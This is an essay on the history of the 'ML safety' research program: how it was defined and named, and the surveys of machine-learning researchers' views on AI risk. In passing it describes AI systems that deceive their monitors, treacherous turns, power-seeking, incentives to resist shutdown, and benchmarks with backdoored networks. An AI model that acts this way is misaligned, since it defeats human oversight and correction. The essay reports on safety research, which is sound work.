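The authors don't seem to have published a reason for either change. Most likely, they wanted the definitions to match the formula. An earlier version of the paper explained the formula's three factors only in a footnote, with a wet floor as the example. A fan dries the floor and reduces the hazard, a warning sign reduces people's exposure, and young adults are less vulnerable to a fall than the elderly. The footnote already described alignment as making systems "avoid creating hazards". By the summer of 2022,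 the organizers were teaching this formula to students, and the main definitions agreed with it.

The placement of some topics also changed. Hendrycks put honest outputs under monitoring in October 2021, but the August 2022 course taught honest models under alignment. Cooperative AI, or research on helping AI systems cooperate, was at first something that "may emerge as a research area" and later became a lecture topic under systemic safety. The organizers kept the name "ML safety" throughout, so the name evidently did not depend on exactly how they divided the field.

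### An engineer's doubts about the four areas

An engineer from the oil and gas industry took the course soon after it opened and found those distinctions unclear. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* (2022), the engineer praised its use of real-world safety principles but called the concepts behind the four areas "rather fuzzy". The engineer published the criticisms alongside comments from Woodside, who had helped create the course.

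One difficulty was distinguishing robustness from alignment. The engineer asked why a model wouldn't be aligned if its goals carried over intact from training to use. The review describes a simulated mouse that researchers trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse still ran to that corner. This looks like both a robustness failure, because the maze was unlike those in training, and an alignment failure, because the mouse had learned the wrong goal.

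Woodside left that question unanswered. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks and his co-author had distinguished robustness from alignment by the source of the hazard. Robustness addresses hazards from outside the model, and alignment addresses hazards from the model itself. This distinction works for the ambulance example but doesn't settle the mouse example, where the change came from outside and the wrong goal was inside.

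Woodside had a stronger answer on monitoring. The engineer thought that monitoring uncovers hidden hazards rather than reducing anyone's exposure to them. Woodside replied that an anomaly detector can recognize a situation too dangerous for an AI system and stop people from using the system there. That reduces exposure, and it is what the detector does when the car meets the ambulance.

The engineer also asked why the course covered cyberdefense, and whether "ML safety" meant protecting humanity from a misaligned AGI or protecting machine-learning systems from criminals. The engineer had the impression that AI safety mostly meant the first. Woodside answered that the two are connected, since someone could steal a responsible developer's models and use them irresponsibly. The engineer also doubted that training image classifiers on rotated pictures would help align a future AGI. Woodside agreed,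 but thought such work could give insight into what robustness requires in general.

The engineer had never worked in machine learning and warned that some of the criticism might reflect ignorance of the field. Parts of the course were also still missing. But the complaint about fuzziness has independent support. The organizers moved honesty from one area to another, and Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that much of the same research could instead be divided into AI security, transparency and machine ethics.

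Overlap among the four areas is only a small problem for the view that the name "ML safety" marks a real difference. Subfields overlap in most sciences. Physical and inorganic chemistry share problems, for example, and chemists still use the word "chemistry" for both. The view depends on whether the four areas together differ from what people were already calling alignment.

### What the program added and what it left out

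The program included at least four kinds of research that many alignment researchers did not count as theirs:

- Robustness of image classifiers. This was already a large field, and the organizers rated adversarial robustness among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. They had a reason for studying images in particular. An attacker can calculate how to alter each pixel to mislead a model, which makes attacks on images much stronger than attacks on text, and they wanted defenses that worked against the strongest attacks.
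- Anomaly detection. This was a smaller field. As of 2022 its most cited paper had a little over 1,000 citations, while one paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000.
- Cyberdefense, including programs that detect intruders, find vulnerabilities and eventually write security patches.
- Forecasting. The idea was to help political and military leaders make fewer rash decisions in a crisis. Researchers could test a forecasting system by giving it only the data from before some historical event and asking it to predict what happened.

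The program made Hendrycks's own specialties, robustness and anomaly detection, part of safety research. We would expect this from Gieryn's account, but we would also expect it if Hendrycks had chosen those specialties because he thought they mattered for safety.

It is harder to establish how foreign alignment researchers considered this work. In a commentary on the paper for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Hendrycks accused the alignment community of "textbook territorialism" and warned its members against sneering at people who studied problems such as adversarial attacks. He was not a neutral witness, but his complaint suggests that at least some members did not welcome such people. The two areas did overlap. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had included distributional shift in 2016, and its goals included systems that notice when they face inputs unlike their training data.

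TW123 and colleagues wrote that their course excluded areas without an experimental machine-learning component, even if reasonable people who worried about existential risk considered those areas valuable. This rules out most of MIRI's mathematical work on idealized agents, as well as arguments about AGI that involve no experiments. For a conceptual overview of AI safety, they recommended Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

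They included some mathematics. The lecture on adversarial robustness covered methods that guarantee how a network will behave within stated limits. But Hendrycks, posting on a forum as Dan H, wrote that useful proofs are rarely feasible for systems as complex as deep neural networks, and that he would not bet much on them.

The requirement for experiments was sometimes inconvenient. Hendrycks gave his highest importance rating to power-averseness, which means training AI systems not to gain more power than they need. Yet the organizers postponed the lecture on it because there was so little experimental research to teach. The postponement is fairly good evidence that they took the requirement seriously.

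In the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and his co-authors also left research on privacy, fairness and AI policy out of their scope, though they strongly supported it. At the 2019 SafeML workshop, "ML safety" had included fairness and privacy, so in this respect they used the name more narrowly than people had before.

The program also had a different idea of progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika measured reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so a success rate of 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times rarer, but no system's failure rate ever reaches zero. Engineers who think this way layer several imperfect safeguards and keep improving all of them.

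Some alignment researchers instead believed there was a central "hard problem", and that a superintelligence would exploit any remaining flaw. The engineer reviewed the course with this view in mind, and thought it could at least buy time while others solved the hard problem. Woodside replied that the course's creators rejected that framing, because there are many hard problems, which people need to work on iteratively. This disagreement is about the nature of the subject, and a new name would neither create nor remove it.

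### Deep learning as well as reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions and learns from rewards, as the boat in the racing game did. Earlier safety researchers had often worked on reinforcement learning. Jan Leike and colleagues, for example, built their 2018 research agenda around it. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, overlaps with reinforcement learning because many agents are neural networks. But most deep-learning researchers work with images or text and never train an agent.

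Hendrycks wrote in his commentary that he and his co-authors focused on reinforcement learning "but also deep learning", so they were broadening the earlier focus. The course also included some reinforcement learning. He expected that an existential catastrophe would probably require agents good at making sequences of decisions, but he thought researchers could often study the relevant problems better outside the usual test environments. These were grid-based toy worlds and a physics simulator for robot bodies.

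Hendrycks's other reason was that most machine-learning researchers did not do reinforcement learning, so an agenda written entirely in its terms would have been of little relevance to people who worked on vision or language. The broader focus could therefore help both research and recruitment, and he gave both reasons in the same paragraph.

### The rule of minimal capabilities externalities

The organizers also wanted safety research that did not make AI systems more powerful in general. This was one of the three pillars of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of forum posts that included *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*. The other two were following the precedents of machine-learning research and paying attention to social factors such as incentives and safety culture.

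Hendrycks and Mazeika explained the rule with three hypothetical models. Model B does better than a starting model, A, on some measure of safety but is no more capable in general. Model C also does better than A on that measure, but it is more capable too. A more capable model can avoid some mistakes but can also do more harm, so it's unclear whether C is safer overall. They called C's extra ability a capabilities externality and recommended aiming for models like B.

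In anomaly detection, for example, a researcher can check this by measuring both how reliably the detector scores strange images higher than normal ones and how accurate the model is on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Hendrycks and Mazeika found that more accurate models tended to be better at detecting anomalies. But some methods improved detection without improving accuracy, and they wanted methods of this kind.

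The rule excluded or discouraged some research that other people considered alignment. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were training language models on human ratings of the models' answers, partly to make them follow instructions. Hendrycks and Mazeika objected that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can amount to making a model more intelligent. They suggested modeling more lasting values, such as friendship and knowledge. They had a similar worry about truthfulness, which combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Making a model more accurate makes it more capable in general, so they advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

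Some researchers argued that certain safety problems only appear in more capable models, so someone has to build these models first. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that there were already plenty of neglected problems to study, and that other researchers would improve capabilities anyway. Some also argued that a well-meaning company should race ahead so that less careful companies do not get there first. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought it "highly dubious" that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and replied that the resources might do more good if spent on safety.

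The program may not always have met its own standard. The engineer suspected that making an image classifier more robust just meant making it better. Woodside answered that robust models tend to have worse ordinary accuracy, and Hendrycks and his co-author reported the same for adversarial training on images. But they acknowledged that for text, training on adversarial examples written by people seemed to improve general capabilities. Forecasting is even harder to defend, because a model that predicts world events better is more capable by most people's standards.

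Even with these exceptions, the rule separated ML safety from much alignment work at AI companies. But Hendrycks and Mazeika set out the rule in 2022, months after the name was in print, so it is better evidence of what the program became than of why its founders chose the name.

### Whether the difference accounts for the name

The argument that the name marks a real difference has two premises and a conclusion:

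1. If "ML safety" were only a new label for alignment, the research under it would be the same as alignment research.
2. It is not the same. The program added large areas such as image-classifier robustness and cyberdefense, and it left out work without experiments.
3. So "ML safety" is not only a new label for alignment.

This argument seems right, though incomplete. Hendrycks also wrote that he had begun brainstorming the content five years before the paper, so he and his co-authors probably didn't put the list together to suit a name.

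But people can also choose content for its appeal, so a difference in content may itself be part of the packaging. There is some evidence that the organizers did this. The 2021 paper's section on external safety kept to experimental research because most of its expected readers were technical machine-learning researchers. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* listed helping to build a safety community among the reasons to study adversarial robustness, and called one form of honesty research "a very easy sell" to machine-learning researchers. The paper changed only the presentation of inner optimization, an alignment topic about systems that come to pursue goals of their own. Hendrycks explained that it introduced the topic through systems theory because he expected this to convince more people.

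Other choices were probably not made only to please machine-learning researchers. The paper proposed building AI systems that could do original moral philosophy. Hendrycks and his co-author said nobody was working on this problem, and they gave it their lowest rating for tractability. They also kept ethics in the paper, despite reporting the objection that associating alignment with ethics would intimidate technical researchers.

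A larger problem is that the argument compares ML safety only with alignment, when "AI safety" was also available and already broad enough to cover robustness, monitoring and much of the rest. Hendrycks and Mazeika used that term for the same content in 2022, when they wrote that "research on AI safety" can be separated into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. *Pragmatic AI Safety* covered many of the same problems under yet another name. If "ML" had marked an important difference in subject matter, the organizers would probably have been more careful about when they used it.

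The "ML" in "ML safety" refers to a method. TW123 and colleagues introduced the course as covering "empirical ML-based AI safety", which makes ML safety the part of AI safety that people can study through machine-learning experiments. This definition leaves room for cyberdefense, where the machine-learning system may be only the tool researchers use to protect something else. With a robust image classifier, the system itself is what they make safer. The field's content is a good reason to prefer "safety" to "alignment", and its method makes "ML" accurate. Neither explains why the organizers put the method in the name when "AI safety" would also have been accurate and was the name they had given their own institution.

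## Avoiding the stigma of existential-risk talk

In the autumn of 2021, Hendrycks explained how he and his co-authors had worded *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in a commentary for issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, most of whose readers already took existential risk from AI seriously. The paper avoided phrases such as "AGI", he wrote, "to prevent alienating readers". It also "kept x-risks implicit, only hinted at them, or used the phrase 'permanent catastrophe'" to avoid needless dismissiveness.

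The strongest evidence for the stigma explanation comes from one of the paper's co-authors, who described the motive himself soon after publication. He had little reason to invent it for readers who might have preferred a franker paper. He also regretted what he had left out, and said he would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection reduces existential risks.

Hendrycks also had a practical reason for avoiding "AGI". He wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety, but by his count only about 2 percent of the papers at NeurIPS in 2021 related to it. He argued that an agenda about AGI alone could not attract so many people, since most academics and many industry researchers would not consider it. He also thought researchers would be better prepared for unprecedented dangers if they had first worked on existing ones.

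Someone who saw no stigma might therefore have left AGI out of an agenda meant for thousands of specialists in images and text. The omission of existential risk is harder to explain this way. A few sentences about extinction would not have narrowed the research problems, so the main reason to leave them out was how readers were likely to react.

### "Toxic words"

Hendrycks and a co-author returned to the subject in May 2022, in a post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series that described the machine-learning field to forum readers. "Safety and value alignment are generally toxic words, currently," they wrote. They thought "safety" was becoming more normal because researchers associated it with respectable subjects such as uncertainty, adversarial robustness and reliability. Researchers often dismissed discussions of superintelligence as "not serious" or "science fiction".

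They traced part of this to the AI winters, which had made it less acceptable to talk about AGI. They compared AGI to nuclear fusion, another technology with a long history of broken promises, and contrasted machine learning with physics, where people can extrapolate over several orders of magnitude without embarrassment. They also blamed safety researchers, who in their view had written few good papers, complained a lot, and made themselves unpopular. That is a separate problem from the stigma of existential risk, and better papers might solve it without any change in vocabulary.

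The two authors said this part of the post came mainly from Hendrycks's experience. He had been in the field for about six years and knew many people in it, but he was also trying to persuade forum readers to change how they dealt with machine-learning researchers. The passage is good evidence of his own beliefs but weaker evidence of what researchers in general thought.

The passage also does not fully fit the name "ML safety". Hendrycks and his co-author called the words "safety" and "value alignment" toxic, but the name keeps "safety". They did not list "AI" as toxic. If Hendrycks already held this view in 2021, he may have hoped to make "safety" more respectable by pairing it with "ML" and starting the agenda with robustness. This is a reasonable guess, but he and his co-author did not discuss the name in the passage, which they wrote eight months after the paper.

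In August 2022 the Center for AI Safety came closer to saying that "AI safety" had a bad reputation. Its announcement of $20,000 in prizes for explanations of the subject that the public could understand quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Legg recalled that ten or twelve years earlier people in the field had regarded AGI as "lunatic fringe" and would roll their eyes and walk away, though fewer did so every year. The Center hoped that fewer people would roll their eyes at AI safety, too.

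The Center probably meant the subject of AI safety rather than the term. It would have been odd for an organization to choose a name that it thought put people off, and it used "AI safety" throughout the announcement.

### The same problems with different reasons

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* has a companion piece for readers who were already worried about existential risk. In the 2022 forum post *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks and his co-author explained that much of the paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They then discussed many of the same problems in terms of existential risk. Hendrycks had already done this in his newsletter commentary, with a line or two on nearly every problem.

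The table compares the reasons for five of the problems. In a "treacherous turn" (third row), an AI system behaves well while people can still correct it, then carries out its real plans once they cannot.

| Problem | Reason in the 2021 paper | Reason for worried readers |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | It warns human operators of unusual hazards and helps catch people who misuse a model. | It helps detect deceptive or rogue AI systems, and engineered microorganisms that pose an existential risk. |
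| Robustness to rare events | Self-driving cars misread unusual stop signs, and automated trading wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes in 2010. | A sufficiently powerful model that accidentally went off the rails would pose an existential risk. |
| Honest models | People can monitor a model more easily if it reports accurately what it knows, and current models make up fluent explanations. | Honesty would prevent many treacherous turns. |
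| AI that can do moral philosophy | New ethical questions, such as how to distribute vaccines fairly, may reveal flaws in a system's objectives. | Humanity might lock in bad values, or spread an ongoing moral catastrophe across the cosmos. |
| Cybersecurity | Attackers could use flaws in ordinary software to control machine-learning systems, or could damage power grids. | Software flaws could let powerful models proliferate, which may be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons. |

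The reasons in the two columns are compatible and differ mainly in how much is at stake. An anomaly detector that spots a misused model today might also help spot a deceptive one later, and a researcher could accept the first reason without having an opinion on the second.

Hendrycks and colleagues hinted at existential risk in the paper. They wrote that malicious people might use machine learning to help develop novel weapons, and cited an article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". The article argues that some future invention, a "black ball", might by default destroy the civilization that made it. Readers who didn't know the article would have seen only a reference about weapons. In the newsletter, Hendrycks explicitly listed "Black Balls" among the existential risks that anomaly detection could reduce.

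Power-seeking is a more striking case. The paper mentions it in part of one sentence, near the end of its alignment section, as an example of an unintended goal that researchers could try to detect and reduce. It is the first problem on the forum post's list, where Hendrycks and his co-author warned that misaligned models that seek power "could permanently disempower humanity".

The paper still included some alarming material. It discussed at some length how AI agents might learn to deceive the people monitoring them, citing simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when they were being tested and Volkswagen cars designed to cheat on emissions tests. It also compared the caution that powerful machine-learning systems would need to the caution people take with nuclear power plants. A skeptical academic could find all this far-fetched, but the paper mostly left out the claim that such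 failures might end in extinction.

Scientists often give different reasons to different audiences. A biologist might stress medical uses in a grant application and evolutionary questions in a lecture, even though neither audience would think less of the other reason. The newsletter commentary makes stigma a more convincing explanation here, since Hendrycks said that he and his co-authors had toned down existential risk because of how readers would react.

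Hendrycks told newsletter readers that the paper's appendix contained a strategy for building the research community and a table rating the problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Effective altruists commonly use these criteria to decide which causes to support. Hendrycks mentioned the strategy right after warning against sneering at researchers outside the alignment community. So the authors had thought about recruitment when they wrote the paper, and were willing to let academic readers see this.

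### Which audience heard which name

If the organizers said "ML" to avoid stigma, one would expect them to use "ML safety" with machine-learning researchers and feel free to say "AI safety" elsewhere. Their usage in 2021 and 2022 only partly followed this pattern.

| Text or event | Main audience | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) | Machine-learning researchers | ML safety |
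| Hendrycks's newsletter commentary (2021) | Readers interested in alignment | ML safety |
| *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022) | Forum readers worried about existential risk | AI safety |
| *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) | AI researchers | AI safety |
| The Center's prize announcement (2022) | Forum readers who might write explanations | AI safety |
| The NeurIPS workshop (2022) | Machine-learning researchers | ML safety |

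The newsletter commentary is one exception. Its readers would not have minded the term "AI safety", yet Hendrycks told them about the benefits of "a larger ML Safety community". He may just have been repeating the name in the paper's title.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* is a more serious exception. Nine months after the first paper, Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika wrote for researchers about "AI safety" and put existential risk in the title. The prize announcement doesn't fit well either. When someone asked who the explanations were for, the organizers answered that the best ones would probably suit either intelligent people who knew nothing about machine learning or machine-learning researchers. So they were willing to have "AI safety" explained under that name to the same researchers with whom they supposedly avoided the term.

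The organizers also spoke openly about existential risk under both names, using "AI safety" in *X-Risk Analysis* and "ML safety" at the workshop. By 2022, at least, the choice of name did not determine how frank they were.

These later examples can't settle why the authors chose "ML" in September 2021. They may have picked it out of caution and kept it after they became less cautious, because by then they had a paper, a course and a summer school with that name. The name does seem to have worked like a brand for a particular set of problems and the events connected with them, whatever the audience.

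### What researchers believed about the risk

One forum reader suspected that Hendrycks was wrong about his colleagues, because the remark about toxic words seemed to conflict with a 2016 survey on the future of AI. The survey covered 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Some of them read a short version of Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system may pursue the objective it was given in ways its designers never wanted. About 70 percent of those who read it said that this was at least a moderately important problem.

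Hendrycks's co-author gave several answers:

- Surveys do not always show how people feel about a research area.
- Agreeing that an argument points to an important problem is different from thinking that people should work on it now. More than 60 percent of those asked had considered Russell's problem a low priority for the present.
- Hendrycks had entered the field at about the time of the survey, so his experience was more recent. The co-author did not want to guess what a repeat of the survey would find.

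The second answer is the best one. A researcher may think a problem is important in principle and still roll their eyes at a colleague who gives up other work for it. The first answer is also partly right, because people face stigma in public but usually answer surveys in private. Many researchers could privately take a risk seriously while each believed the others would laugh. If so, both the survey and Hendrycks's impression would be accurate. But surveys can't refute an impression if its defenders always reply that surveys miss how people really feel, so testing it requires some other kind of evidence.

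In February and early March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 86 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, for 40 to 60 minutes each (Gates, 2022). Gates recruited them with unsolicited emails that did not mention risks from advanced AI. Most were men, and most were senior graduate students in the United States or Europe. Gates asked when they expected AGI and then presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems would have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off.

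Many of the researchers accepted the first argument, partly because they saw similar problems in existing systems. They were less willing to accept the second. Several expected people to be able to turn the machine off, and others thought nobody would design AI systems that way. Some believed AGI would never arrive. Complaints about public fears and comparisons with the *Terminator* films were also common.

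So a good deal of the resistance came from disagreement. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible has a reason to reject research on it, whatever words its advocates use. But the complaints about *Terminator* suggest that embarrassment mattered too, since these researchers didn't want their field associated with the films.

Gates also found that roughly 76 percent of the researchers had heard of "AI safety", compared with 39 percent for "AI alignment". The name "AI safety", which Hendrycks and his co-authors didn't use, was therefore already familiar to most of the people they wanted to reach, though Gates did not ask whether the researchers liked it.

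The interviews also show that it was possible to talk frankly with researchers about existential risk. Gates and others later analyzed an enlarged set of 97 interviews, in which 51 percent of the researchers reported, five to six months after being interviewed, that the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This effect was self-reported, and a private talk with a polite interviewer is much gentler than peer review.

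*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides more recent survey evidence. Severin Field contacted 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. The headline figure is that 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but the full results are less clear-cut.

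In the same survey, 43 percent agreed that such risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed that researchers should be concerned about the risks and also that the risks were overstated. Another question found that 42 percent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Only 17 percent thought that safety work often slowed important progress and wasted time.

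Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas. About 63 percent had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew the idea better were somewhat less likely to say that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field suggested that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. That may be so, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.23), and the sample included safety researchers, who know these terms and are also worried.

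The survey has limited value for judging a decision made in 2021. Field acknowledged that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. The respondents also answered after ChatGPT's release and after many well-known scientists had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement about extinction from AI. Even if the stigma had been severe in 2021, it could have faded a good deal by then.

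### How researchers reacted to different presentations

Gates ran a small pilot study with Collin Burns, who had written papers with Hendrycks, comparing different ways of presenting AI safety to see whether talk of existential risk put researchers off. They gave introductory material to 28 researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at three large machine-learning conferences in 2021. The researchers rated eight texts and talks from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, agreed with it and found it informative.

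In the combined ranking, from best to worst, the eight were:

1. *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt
2. Gates's own talk about the interviews
3. An essay by Sam Bowman, a specialist in language models, urging colleagues to engage with AI safety
4. John Schulman's answers to frequent arguments about alignment
5. *Of Myths and Moonshine*, an essay by Stuart Russell
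6. A talk on alignment research by Paul Christiano
7. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment might be hard
8. A talk by Joseph Carlsmith on existential risk from AI that seeks power

The researchers generally preferred technical material written for them by other machine-learning researchers, so Steinhardt and Schulman, two of Hendrycks's co-authors on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, did fairly well. Several researchers commented that they disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fear. They asked for realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation.

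Readers of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, the post that reported the results, pointed out that the eight pieces differed in content as well as presentation, so the results may not support the way Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote as strongly as they appear to. Steinhardt made no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentioned alignment, so a researcher could agree with everything in his posts and go on working as before. One reader thought a piece with nothing about AI risk might have won.

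Gates agreed the differences in content were important. Another reader suggested showing people the same texts under different authors' names, because researchers may call a stranger's argument "speculative" but find the same argument deep when it comes from someone they respect. Gates thought status probably mattered, but did not expect to have the resources to test this.

Gates's own talk is the most interesting result for the stigma explanation, because it came second despite discussing alignment and existential risk at length. It was also about the opinions of people like the raters, and it answered their usual objections. With only 28 raters, the exact order isn't very reliable, but the ranking suggests that machine-learning researchers could tolerate a discussion of extinction if the speaker seemed to understand their field.

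No one in the study read *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and a commenter wondered how it would have done. A better test would have compared two versions of that paper, identical except that one discussed existential risk openly.

Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, tried both approaches in person, though not in a formal experiment. Hobbhahn (2022), *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, draws on conversations with between 100 and 200 people, from undergraduates to professors, ranging from long discussions to brief chats beside a poster. Most people were more open to the subject than he had expected. They were less likely to take him seriously when he began with existential risk, and more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding what happens inside a model. He advised others to begin with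 technical problems too.

His account closely supports Hendrycks's judgment. It is the best evidence here about presentation alone, because the same person raised the same general subject in different ways. Academics also told Hobbhahn that working on AI safety could harm their careers, since they might fail to publish or other academics might not take them seriously. This is stigma in the ordinary sense, a social penalty that people expect whatever they believe themselves, and surveys of belief are likely to miss it.

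However, he did not assign his approaches at random or count the reactions. He wrote that conversations had become much easier over about three years, but he could not tell how much of this was due to his improved explanation, his greater seniority or advances in AI. His few conversations with professors went worse than those with students. He suggested that professors had more invested in their existing research and had seen earlier waves of enthusiasm collapse, which would make them hard to persuade whatever terms were used.

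Hobbhahn's experience suggests that the name "AI safety" itself carried little stigma. He took a poster titled "AI safety introduction - questions welcome" to meetings of about 150 and 200 doctoral students, and people came to talk to him. Some assumed that AI safety meant fairness, medical AI or self-driving cars, which he blamed on poor communication by the AI safety community. But if they associated the name with those topics rather than extinction, calling the field "ML safety" would have avoided little stigma among them.

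Field's survey included the only randomized comparison. After rating a set of statements about AI, each respondent read one of four pieces and rated the same statements again. One piece was an excerpt from the Russell essay that Gates and Burns had used. Another was a famous warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about technologies other than AI, and a third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI in the near future. The fourth was a *Wired* news story that did not mention AGI or existential risk.

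Field found a slight shift toward concern overall, but the readings had no statistically significant effect, and the frightening pieces produced no clear backlash compared with the news story. This is some evidence against the idea that open talk of catastrophe drives researchers away. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so only a large backlash would have shown up. The respondents had also just answered questions about AGI and catastrophic risk, so even those who read the news story already had these subjects in mind.

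Some written answers were still scornful. Asked what was most implausible or problematic about the reading, one respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another compared the argument to the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for extrapolating from the growth of computing power. Russell's excerpt got the most favorable ratings, although it was openly about the dangers of AI. His standing in the field may have helped.

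Hendrycks was probably right that existential-risk talk put off many machine-learning researchers in 2021. Hobbhahn's experience and the comments in the Gates and Burns study both support this. But researchers seem to have been most put off when the speaker was an outsider, argued philosophically or began with extinction. Many were willing to consider the same danger when someone they trusted explained it in technical terms.

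### From "AGI" to "ML"

Hendrycks told newsletter readers why the paper avoided the term "AGI" and why it said little about existential risk, but not why its title used "ML" instead of "AI". *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* and the passage on toxic words don't explain that choice either, so the connection between the stigma and "ML" has to be inferred.

There is a reasonable case for the inference. The authors were choosing their words for a skeptical audience, and since they worried about "AGI" in the text, they probably thought about the title too. "AI safety" was also the name of a community, many of whose members wrote on internet forums and had ties to effective altruism. The authors could have used a new name to show other researchers that they did not have to join that community. In that case, the authors would have been avoiding an association with certain people as well as with the idea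 of extinction.

But the authors could also have chosen "ML safety" without any such calculation. The main text of the paper hardly uses the term "AI". It mentions "AI policy" and AI's economic impact when discussing related research, but otherwise refers to "ML systems", "ML models", "ML agents" and "the ML community", and it defines the field as a kind of "ML research". "AI safety" would have looked out of place. The authors were writing for people who called their own field machine learning, and they used that name even for subjects that carried no stigma.

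"AI safety" was also an acceptable term among those people. Steinhardt and Schulman had already used it in the title of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the NeurIPS 2021 call for papers listed it as a topic, next to fairness and privacy. If Hendrycks and his co-authors had called their paper "Unsolved Problems in AI Safety" and changed nothing else, the reaction would probably have been much the same.

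Fear of stigma therefore explains well why the paper leaves out AGI and extinction, but it explains the name less well. The authors may have liked "ML" partly because it sounded less like science fiction. However, the name could have protected them only a little, since it kept "safety", the word Hendrycks later called toxic.

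## Suiting conferences and their reviewers

Hendrycks and his colleagues could have had a reason to prefer a machine-learning name even if nobody in the field had ever dismissed AI safety. Conferences decide which work gets published, and hiring depends largely on publications.

In the same 2022 forum post that called "safety" a toxic word, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside explained to outsiders how the field works. Hendrycks went through the NeurIPS 2021 papers by hand and estimated that about 2 percent were related to safety, which would be roughly 47 of the 2,334 accepted. He and Woodside wanted more than 30 percent of all machine-learning research to be related to safety, which at NeurIPS would have meant about 700 papers.

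The 2 percent figure depends on what counts as safety. A later tally of NeurIPS and two other large conferences found 31 safety papers among the 4,674 they accepted in 2021, or 0.7 percent. On either count, the existing specialists could not have closed the gap by writing more. Thousands of researchers with other interests would have had to take up the subject, and few would do so unless it could earn them publications.

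### How a topic becomes a subfield

A topic becomes a subfield of machine learning when enough people can publish on it, since no official body recognizes new subfields. Researchers usually get there by starting with a narrow problem and a way to score results.

The goal of making sure nobody has tampered with a model is too vague to work on. A researcher can turn it into a benchmark by collecting many networks, planting backdoors (also called Trojans) in some, and scoring detection programs on how well they tell the two kinds apart. Anyone can then enter a program, and even a small improvement is visible. Hendrycks and Woodside thought finding a good metric was the first step in working on any new problem. They distrusted scores that rely heavily on human judges, who are slow, expensive and inconsistent.

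Competitions, workshops and citations follow the benchmark. The program's ML Safety Newsletter advertised a Trojan detection contest at NeurIPS 2022 with $50,000 in prizes. The same issue announced $625,000 for programs that forecast world events, $100,000 for models that recognize when a moral question is ambiguous, and $100,000 for papers at the ML safety workshop. The total of $875,000 was a lot of money in a field where, according to Hendrycks and Woodside, companies usually awarded academics $50,000 or $100,000.

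A name matters at some of these steps much more than at others.

| Step | Who decides | How much the name matters |
|---|---|---|
| Building a benchmark | The researchers who build it | Hardly at all, since a detector works or fails whatever people call the field |
| Getting a paper accepted | Reviewers and area chairs | A little, through the title and keywords |
| Entering the call for papers | The conference's program chairs | A good deal, since they are choosing names for topics |
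| Holding a workshop | The conference's workshop selectors | A good deal, since the title tells them and possible participants what to expect |
| Gaining citations | Other authors | Somewhat, since a shared name makes related papers easier to find |
| Winning a grant | The funder's staff and reviewers | It depends on how the funder words its own call |

NeurIPS has told authors that it uses the keywords they submit to assign reviewers and area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers. But it warned them not to expect much from choosing a convenient keyword. If a paper proposes a new algorithm and has no experiments, for example, marking it as learning theory will not necessarily improve its chances.

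### Prestige as part of the plan

Hendrycks and Woodside estimate that a doctoral student at a top university is the lead author of about two papers at leading conferences over five or six years. Those who become professors at such universities usually have at least eight. A student who spends two or three years on a subject that reviewers will not accept could therefore end up with half the typical number of papers.

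The two authors wrote that researchers neglected safety partly because it had low prestige and was associated with people who hold strange-sounding views. They proposed giving researchers interesting, well-defined tasks and paying for workshops and prizes.

Hendrycks and Woodside also cared about academic standing because machine-learning methods go out of date quickly. They doubted that anyone worried about safety in the late 2000s could have invented a technique still useful in 2022. But such a person could have helped more safety researchers become professors, who would by then have had students of their own. Datasets and research communities survive a change of methods, so the two regarded building them as safety work in itself.

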